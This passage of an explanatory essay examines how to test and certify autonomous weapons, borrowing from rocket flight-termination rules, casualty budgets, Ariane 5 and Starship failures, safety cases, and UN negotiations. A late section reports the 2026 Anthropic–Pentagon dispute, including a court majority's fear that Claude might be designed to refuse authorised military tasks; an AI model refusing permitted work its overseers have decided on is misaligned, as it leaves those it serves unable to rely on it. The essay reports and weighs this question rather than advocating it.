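The council requires specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before an autonomous system can replace the radio command. The rules go into a file called the *mission data load*, and Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page provides a timeline and a template of test cases for checking it. With the equipment installed on the rocket, testers can fit the satellite antenna with a cover that feeds it signals from a simulated flight, and check that the computer lets a normal flight continue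 and destroys one that breaks a rule. Engineers also have to consider faults such as a single changed bit in memory, a clock that runs too fast, or a flood of random messages.

NASA tried an early version on a real rocket without connecting it to explosives. One processor carried rules that a normal flight would obey. Another had three extra rules that the flight would break, so that it would issue three destruct commands. Both behaved as planned, even though one of the two satellite receivers lost its signal at lift-off and never regained it during the flight. One flight is little evidence of reliability, but it tested the system's decisions in real conditions without any risk that the system would destroy the rocket.

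Independent reviewers must examine the termination software before production begins, and any later change must go through the same process. NASA has had a separate facility in West Virginia for this kind of review since 1993. The eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, which sets out US rules for commercial launches, requires a team from outside the development organisation to test safety-critical software. It also forbids people from approving their own work.

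This process is feasible partly because the software takes only seven numbers as input, covering position, velocity and time. Five values for each give 78,125 combinations, compared with 244 million for the munition's twelve factors. Small changes in position or velocity also usually produce small changes in the predicted landing point, so each test is a much better guide to results at nearby points than it is for an image classifier.

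Even so, testing alone does not show how reliable the system is. The standard requires a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, which would take about 3,000 failure-free trials to demonstrate directly. The Range Commanders Council instead considers the requirement met if engineers follow the standard's rules for design, component tests and pre-flight checks.

### A budget for casualties

US rules for commercial launches, known as Part 450, limit the danger to the public with a number. A *casualty* is a death or serious injury. To calculate the expected number of casualties from a launch, analysts list the ways the rocket could fail and add up:

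expected casualties = sum of (probability of failure × casualty area × people per square kilometre)

The *casualty area* is the area in which the debris would kill or seriously injure a person. For an invented rocket, the sum might be:

| Failure | Probability per launch | Casualty area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fails over the cleared zone | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
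| Rocket breaks up over thinly populated land | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Rocket turns towards a town and the destruct system fails | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.00003 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.00008** |

The limit for the public is 0.0001, or one expected casualty per 10,000 launches, so this launch could go ahead. The probability in the third row is based on the assumptions that the rocket turns towards the town once in 1,000 launches and that the destruct system then fails in one of every 1,000 such cases. Without a destruct system, the expected casualties in this row alone would be 0.001 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 0.03, or 300 times the limit.

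The limit covers debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects together. Until 2016 each hazard had its own limit of 30 casualties per million launches, according to a US government rule on govinfo. The new limit of 100 per million is close to the old total of 90. The regulator also wanted a number no more precise than the uncertainty in the calculation allowed.

A separate limit caps the risk to each member of the public at one in a million per launch. Without it, a launch could expose a single farmer near the route to a risk of one in 10,000 and still meet the collective limit.

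Another rule covers rare failures that would hurt many people. Analysts assume the failure has happened and calculate the *conditional expected casualties*. For the town in the table, this is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. If the figure is above 0.001 for an area the operator does not control, the operator needs a way to abort the flight or enough demonstrated reliability to satisfy the regulator. If the figure is above 0.01, an abort system must meet the 0.999 standard. Below that, a less strict standard applies. An FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes one way to meet it but does not cover the software.

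Armed forces could calculate a similar budget for the example munition, but they would need different inputs. Debris from a rocket falls without regard to where people are, so population density is a reasonable measure. A munition that mistakes a bus for a tank steers towards the passengers. The analysts would therefore need to know how often it attacks each kind of wrong object and how many people are usually inside or nearby. They might estimate:

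| Event | Probability per flight | Casualties if it happens | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an occupied bus | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Attack on a tractor | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Attack on a real tank with unnoticed civilians nearby | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | | | **0.02** |

Only the last row uses population density. Its assumptions are that half of all flights end in an attack on a tank, the warhead's casualty area is 0.002 square kilometres, and there are five unnoticed civilians per square kilometre.

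The total is 200 times the launch limit, and a force that used 200 munitions could expect four casualties. The total is also sensitive to the analysts' assumptions. If the munition attacked buses ten times as often as they assumed, perhaps because the enemy had started hiding vehicles at bus depots, the total would rise from 0.02 to 0.11 expected casualties per munition.

Rocket analysts face some of the same uncertainty. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, Part 450 requires the estimate to account for all earlier flights of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances, so a maker cannot simply assume that its own rocket will do better. A weapon's budget could follow the same principle if armed forces pooled their records of wrong attacks by earlier munitions. Those records would probably be incomplete, since a mistaken attack behind enemy lines is much easier to overlook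 than a crashed rocket.

The munition would have difficulty meeting the conditional rule over farmland. An attack on a bus causes 20 casualties, 2,000 times the level that requires a highly reliable abort system. But an abort system based on position would not detect that the target was a bus, and the munition would not have a long enough record to demonstrate its reliability. Over desert that the army had closed and checked, the conditional figure might be low enough. The budget would then at least give a commander a clear reason to use the munition over the desert but not over farmland.

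### Ariane 5 and reused software

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5's inertial units converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the value became too large.

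The software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut the unit down. The backup ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read an error report from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The rocket began to break up about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited.

The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the failed calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had protected four of seven similar values against this kind of error, but not the one that caused the failure, partly to limit the computer's workload. Nobody had tested the inertial unit with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path. Such a test would have revealed the fault on the ground.

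This was more a validation failure than a programming one, because the software met its Ariane 4 specification. Part 450 now requires launch operators to have policies for checking reused software against its safety requirements.

A munition's designers could make the same mistake with very simple software. The boundary monitor in the earlier example turned the munition back 125 metres from the edge of its search area, which was enough at 30 metres per second. If engineers reused that setting in a munition that flew twice as fast, the munition would need 410 metres to turn back and could fly up to 285 metres outside the area. Even thorough test results for a monitor therefore apply only to the vehicle engineers tested it on.

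Ariane 5's self-destruct system worked. As the rocket came apart, the boosters pulled away from the main stage and broke an electrical connection, which triggered the explosives. That system didn't depend on the faulty navigation data that the main computer had used. RCC 319 requires similar independence. If a rocket's guidance and termination systems share an inertial unit, they have to check it against another source after every critical flight event.

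### Starship and the late break-up

The first flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, showed that a correct safety command is not enough if it takes effect too late. The rocket left its planned path, and the onboard safety system issued a command to destroy it. The rocket broke up about four minutes after launch. Elon Musk said the system took nearly a minute to destroy it, much longer than expected (Fortune, 2023).

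Accounts differ on where the delay occurred. In a letter to SpaceX quoted by the local news site MyRGV, the FAA reports that the system issued the self-destruct command and that an "unexpected delay" followed before the break-up. Fortune describes a delay in the command itself. The FAA's account seems more reliable, and it suggests that the computer detected the danger but the destruct system did not break up the rocket as quickly as its designers expected.

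A rocket moving at 500 metres per second travels 125 metres in a quarter of a second and 25 kilometres in 50 seconds. A 50-second delay could therefore undermine the calculation used to place the safety line. Nobody was reported injured, partly because of where the rocket was when it failed.

The FAA (2023) closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system and stricter control of design changes. SpaceX said it had improved the system's reliability, according to SpaceNews. SpaceX's licence had covered only one launch, and the FAA required evidence of the corrective actions before it would allow another. A review of the munition after a wrong attack could similarly require its makers to show that they had corrected the cause.

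### A terminator for the example munition

Designers could give the munition its own termination unit, separate from the software that searches for tanks. The unit would have its own battery, clock and position sensors, and would store only the boundary and the time limit. If the munition crossed the boundary or exceeded the time limit, the unit would disable the fuze and bring the munition down. This is a stricter form of run-time monitor because it ends the flight instead of correcting the course.

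RCC 319 also covers missiles and drones on test ranges, so the munition's trial flights might need a termination system anyway. The requirement applies only while the range is responsible for safety, so it does not oblige an army to keep the system in wartime.

Several details of the standard would suit the permanent version. The launcher could block the munition's release until the termination unit had passed a self-test. Another person, or a separate program, could check each mission's data before launch, because an operator who mistyped one digit might place the search area over a town, and the unit would then keep the munition inside it. Checking a rocket's rules can take weeks and an army may have only minutes, but a computer can compare a search area with a map of towns and hospitals almost immediately.

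Independent software review would also work well for the termination unit. As with a run-time monitor, the unit's approval would remain valid when the classifier is updated. Reviewing each new classifier would be slower and less conclusive.

Testers would need to examine the munition's warhead and airframe as closely as its computer. Because of what happened with Starship, they would have good reason to fire the termination system on complete munitions in flight and measure how far the pieces travel.

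### Where the comparison breaks down

Space launch safety relies heavily on keeping people out of the way. Part 450 requires operators to identify hazard areas on land, at sea and in the air, and then to publicise, survey, control or evacuate them as far as the risk limits require. An army that announced where its weapons would search would give civilians a chance to leave, but it would also warn the tank crews. It could issue such a warning for a minefield or a defended border zone, but usually not for a surprise attack. Even with a warning, some residents would be too ill or frightened to leave.

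A rocket also has a planned path. Before launch, engineers simulate that path and the ways the rocket might depart from it, so the termination computer can detect a serious deviation. The munition has no single correct path through its search area because it goes wherever it sees something that might be a tank. A sharp turn could mean that it has found a target or that it is about to attack a bus. Farrell and colleagues count the difficulty of modelling an unpredictable environment among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems, and the munition's environment includes its targets.

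Launch safety rules mostly deal with faults and weather rather than an enemy. One rule ends a flight when tracking data disappear. This makes sense for a rocket, but if munitions followed the same rule, an enemy could bring down every one in the area by jamming satellite signals. The designers could let a munition continue on its inertial sensors for a few minutes, but its position error would grow during that time. If the error grew by 10 metres a minute, for example, a 10-minute allowance would add 100 metres to the safety margin along the boundary. To guard against false signals, the termination unit would need a second position estimate of the kind suggested earlier for monitors.

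Destroying an uncrewed rocket is normally the safe choice, but even space launch has exceptions. Part 450 requires operators to design their limits to avoid an abort that would put the public at more risk than continuing the flight, since debris from a rocket destroyed over a city could do more harm than letting it pass. The decision is harder with crewed rockets because the crew needs time to escape. RCC 319 provides for a delay between engine shutdown and destruction for this purpose, and NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that NASA must add its own requirements to those of the launch ranges.

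Ending the munition's flight is usually safe if it comes down in an empty field with its fuze disabled. Over a village street, even the falling airframe could kill someone, so the termination unit would need a map of acceptable places to crash. Weapons that defend ships, as in the earlier example, often have no safe way to fail.

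## How safe is safe enough

Space launch regulators can compare a launch's expected casualties with a published limit. Autonomous weapons have no such limit, so the officials who approve them have to combine test results, proofs, design arguments and rules for use into a single judgement, then decide how much risk to accept.

### A safety case for the example munition

In several industries, engineers organise this kind of evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Engineers start with the main claim and divide it into smaller claims until a test, a calculation or a record can support each one.

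Suppose the makers of the example munition claim that it will make a wrong attack on fewer than one flight in 1,000 if an army launches it only over closed desert, around midday in a dry summer. Their safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead cannot arm before launch or outside the search area | Fuze tests, proof of the boundary check, trials of the termination unit | Strong, if the position estimate is right |
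| Blast and fragments stay within the planned distance | Live warhead trials | Strong in the open, weaker beside vehicles full of ammunition |
| Commanders use the munition only in the approved conditions | Software that rejects other places and times, training records | Fairly strong |
| The munition performed well in tests under those conditions | 2,995 flights without a wrong attack, an independent test set, trials against an opposing team | Strong for the version that flew |
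| It will perform well in this war | A survey of the area, intelligence about the enemy | Weak |

The argument fails because it assumes that a weapon that performed well in tests will perform well in this war. The test flights covered only the vehicles, weather and decoys that the testers had, and the enemy can introduce others.

A rough calculation shows how much the error rate depends on this step. Suppose the munition makes a wrong attack on one flight in 1,000 if the war resembles the tests, but on one flight in 20 if the enemy has found a deception that works. If the assessors put the chance of such a deception at 10%, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or about one flight in 170. Even if the munition never made a mistake in test conditions, the rate would only fall to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one flight in 200. To justify an estimate of one in 500 with the original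 test error rate, the assessors would have to show that the chance of a successful deception is about 2% or less, and flights on a range provide little evidence about that.

The assessors could make approval conditional on the results of a first batch of ten munitions. But if the enemy's deception worked on one flight in 20, there would be only a 40% chance of seeing it in ten flights.

A safety case can also fail because the people writing it already believe the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod aircraft fire over Afghanistan found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left open more than 40% of the hazards they identified. People could easily make the same assumption about a munition that had done well in an earlier war.

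### A gun that fires only at missiles

The same kind of argument is much stronger for a ship's gun that engages only incoming missiles. The American Phalanx, for example, has its own radar and can fire without an operator approving each target. Suppose such a gun fires only at objects within two kilometres, moving faster than 200 metres per second, and on course to hit the ship.

Radar measures all three of these conditions fairly directly, and an enemy can do little to change them, because a missile that flies slowly or away from the ship is not much of a threat to it. Test results are therefore much more likely to hold in war, since an anti-ship missile has to approach its target in any war. Civilian objects rarely meet all three conditions at sea. Iran Air Flight 655, for example, was about four kilometres up and would have been out of the gun's range. The crew can also switch the gun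 off when friendly aircraft are near.

Even so, such guns have hit friendly ships and aircraft. In February 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metallic decoys from the battleship USS Missouri and hit the battleship. In June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing the target for an exercise. Both crew members survived. A safety case for the gun would therefore need a further claim about friendly ships and aircraft in the line of fire. Its makers could support that claim with restricted firing directions and rules for exercises.

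### What counts as acceptable

The limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 flights was an arbitrary choice. A government would need a standard to justify that figure or a different one.

The strictest standard is no unintended deaths. Trials can't show that a weapon meets it, however many are completed without such a death. Testers would need evidence that no one other than an intended target can be within the weapon's reach, which might be possible in parts of the deep sea but hardly anywhere on land. Artillery, bombs and riflemen don't meet this standard either. An army that applied it only to autonomous weapons might replace them with something that kills more bystanders.

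British safety law usually requires a risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means an employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The idea goes back to Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of an underground road gave way.

Suppose a second sensor costs £5,000 per munition and cuts the rate of wrong attacks from one flight in 200 to one in 400. If a wrong attack kills two people on average, the sensor prevents 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005 deaths per munition, at a cost of £1 million per death prevented. The British government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million in its appraisals, so the makers should fit the sensor.

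ALARP requires the makers to know what each possible safeguard would cost and how many deaths it would prevent in war. The number of deaths prevented depends on the wartime failure rate, which the safety case could not establish. The standard also needs an upper limit, or a very dangerous weapon would pass if nobody could afford to improve it. For industrial risks, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests a limit of one death a year per 10,000 members of the public exposed. There is no agreed equivalent for civilians near a battle, and one would be harder to justify, because a farmer in the search area bears the risk without sharing the benefit or having any say in the decision.

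A third possible standard is compliance with the law of war, which depends on what the commander could reasonably expect from each attack and sets no failure rate. To apply it, the commander needs to know how often the munition attacks the wrong thing in the target area, and who is likely to be there. In the earlier base-rate example, a score of 0.93 meant only a 12% chance that the object was armoured. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't quantify doubt, but attacking on a 12% chance of a military target would be hard to defend. Using the same munition against a large armoured column might be lawful, so an average failure rate cannot show whether a particular attack is lawful.

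### The comparison with soldiers

Others would accept an autonomous weapon if it caused fewer unintended deaths than a person would. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for this standard in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain before firing. It does not get angry or frightened, and it need not force new information into a pattern it already expects, as Arkin thought the crew of the Vincennes had done.

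Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He did not claim that machines could already do better, and he later supported a moratorium until they could.

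The best reply is that the survey measured misconduct, whereas the example munition's main problem is error. The munition would never abuse a prisoner, but it could mistake a combine harvester for a tank, which a soldier at close range would rarely do. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke programmed rules. It would have the same weakness as a run-time monitor that has to recognise civilians.

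Testing Arkin's claim would require knowing how often attacks by soldiers and by machines go wrong on similar missions. Armed forces don't publish this rate for soldiers and probably don't know it. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but that figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that went wrong.

Records of civilian deaths are even less reliable. For *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the American-led coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. These figures also do not separate mistakes from deaths that commanders had foreseen and accepted.

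Even with perfect records, the comparison would need many attacks. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong target in 1% of attacks and the munition does so in 0.5%. Analysts would need about 4,700 attacks by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

They would also have to choose which humans to compare the weapon with. An infantryman 100 metres from a vehicle sees much more than a pilot five kilometres above it. The fairest comparison is probably an operator who approves attacks using the munition's camera, since that is the realistic alternative while the radio link works. If the link is jammed, the alternative might be artillery or no attack.

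A lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If an autonomous weapon made half as many mistakes per attack but an army carried out four times as many attacks, the number of mistakes would double.

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, cites human error to argue that governments are focusing on the wrong safeguard. Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings instead proposed "meaningful human certification", which would require evidence before a weapon is used that it performs better than people would. The Gettysburg shootdown and Holbrook and colleagues' experiments give her argument some support.

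Certification, however, needs a test whose results will hold in the war, which is the weakest step in the munition's safety case. Cummings could answer that a certifier can refuse approval when the evidence is inadequate, and she has long been sceptical of how reliably computers recognise images. A strict certifier might well approve the ship's gun and reject the munition for use over farmland, so her standard is less permissive than it may sound. A government could also require both certification and human approval, but human approval would require a radio link.

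### Review, restriction or prohibition

The United States considers existing law, national weapons reviews and rigorous testing sufficient. Like Russia and some other states, it opposes new binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that automation can reduce civilian harm, for example through more accurate guidance or munitions that deactivate themselves. Russia made a similar argument at a September 2026 meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also wanted each state to decide how people control its weapons.

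The main objection is that every state then judges its own weapons, mostly in secret and by its own standard. The 2026 US audit found gaps even though the country has detailed rules. Supporters of the American position can reply that a treaty would leave most testing to states anyway, because few would let foreigners inspect their software. In September, for instance, Türkiye insisted that the UN experts' report should not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

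The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that go further than existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and on using those that are designed to target people or that people trigger by their presence. It would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships, because other objects can change status. A civilian bus, for example, may carry soldiers in the morning and be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

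The ban on targeting people has a practical advantage, because a reviewer can check a weapon's target types without estimating a failure rate. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, including by killing people who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police or armed groups would acquire these weapons. A person might be trying to surrender even in a sealed and fortified border zone, where a state might argue that anyone who enters is very probably a combatant.

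The restriction to military objects would help less with recognition errors. The example munition already searches only for armoured vehicles, but it would still attack a harvester it misclassified. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also require somebody to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Testers might know fairly well that a munition makes a wrong attack on one flight in 200 but be unable to predict which flight.

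Human Rights Watch has campaigned against autonomous weapons since *Losing Humanity* (2012), which it wrote with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. *Losing Humanity* argued that soldiers need to understand other people's intentions, partly by recognising their emotions. In its example, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person could see that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

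A frightened soldier might also shoot, and testers could add this scene to a trial. But they could not add every scene like it, and someone would still have to decide what the right response was, which is known as the oracle problem.

The best reply to Human Rights Watch is that some attacks, such as shooting down a missile over open sea, need very little judgement at the moment of firing. The group's argument therefore supports restrictions more strongly than a ban on every autonomous weapon. Ban campaigners have partly accepted this, since Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition now call for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

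### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, raised the question of reliability. Anthropic had a $200 million contract to bring its models into military work, but it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

*Automized Killings* (2026), an article in the student magazine Her Campus, quotes both sides. Anthropic said that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It said the department had not accepted its offer to work together on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that operational decisions were the military's role, and that the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

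Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the department needed "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricted its defence business.

Anthropic is arguing about what the technology can do now and Hegseth about who gets to decide, so both could be right. The Pentagon could agree that Claude is too unreliable for the task and still object to a supplier enforcing that limit, especially since the Pentagon's own rules require testing before any autonomous weapon enters service. Anthropic could reply that aircraft makers also set operating limits, and that a maker may know a model's weaknesses better than a buyer does. Neither side seems to have based its argument on published tests of Claude in a weapon.

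The courts have reached different results on two separate legal rules. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). She later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*).

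On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. This is also a reliability concern, because a commander cannot depend on software that may refuse a lawful task. The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" its position, while Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The reported rulings concerned the government's powers and conduct, and did not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

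### What the UN experts agreed

UN negotiators have had to decide what testing and predictability to require of weapons that states may not want to describe. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a text from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

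On 4 September 2026, the chair stated for the record that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The United Nations transcript shows that the definition covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, and that a class is different from a particular formation that people have identified. The example munition would therefore count as autonomous under the UN text, as it does under the American directive.

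According to the ICRC, the draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for testing in realistic and variable environments, for traceability and explainability, and for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

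The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records that states disagreed about several of these terms in the final week. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to specify realistic simulations. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might establish how a weapon would perform. Stop Killer Robots, on the other side of the debate, had urged caution about tests based on "realistic simulations". Both concerns seem reasonable, given what simulators can and cannot reproduce.

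Australia and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable". With such a qualifier, prediction need not be perfect, but one state could accept a wrong attack on one flight in 100 while another allowed only one in 10,000. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms without distinct legal meanings. Ukraine responded to doubts about predictability and reliability by arguing that any responsible user would want a weapon to have both.

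On 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed terms and explained what they required. He also changed the requirement to ensure that people "understand" a weapon so that it only had to be ensured that they "can understand" it because, according to the United Nations transcript, "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The new wording might be satisfied if the munition's makers wrote a clear 400-page account of its errors, even if the officer launching it had never opened the document. Training requirements could prevent this, but only if armed forces enforced them.

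The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The chair told the September preparatory meeting that the report contained measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. He also listed human judgement and control, and accountability, among the agreed elements. He did not mention a maximum failure rate or a required number of tests. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

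The report is not a treaty, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. The experts recommended that the convention's review conference endorse their elements and decide how the work should continue.

That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states had supported such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

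Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 member states could also block a common standard for testing.
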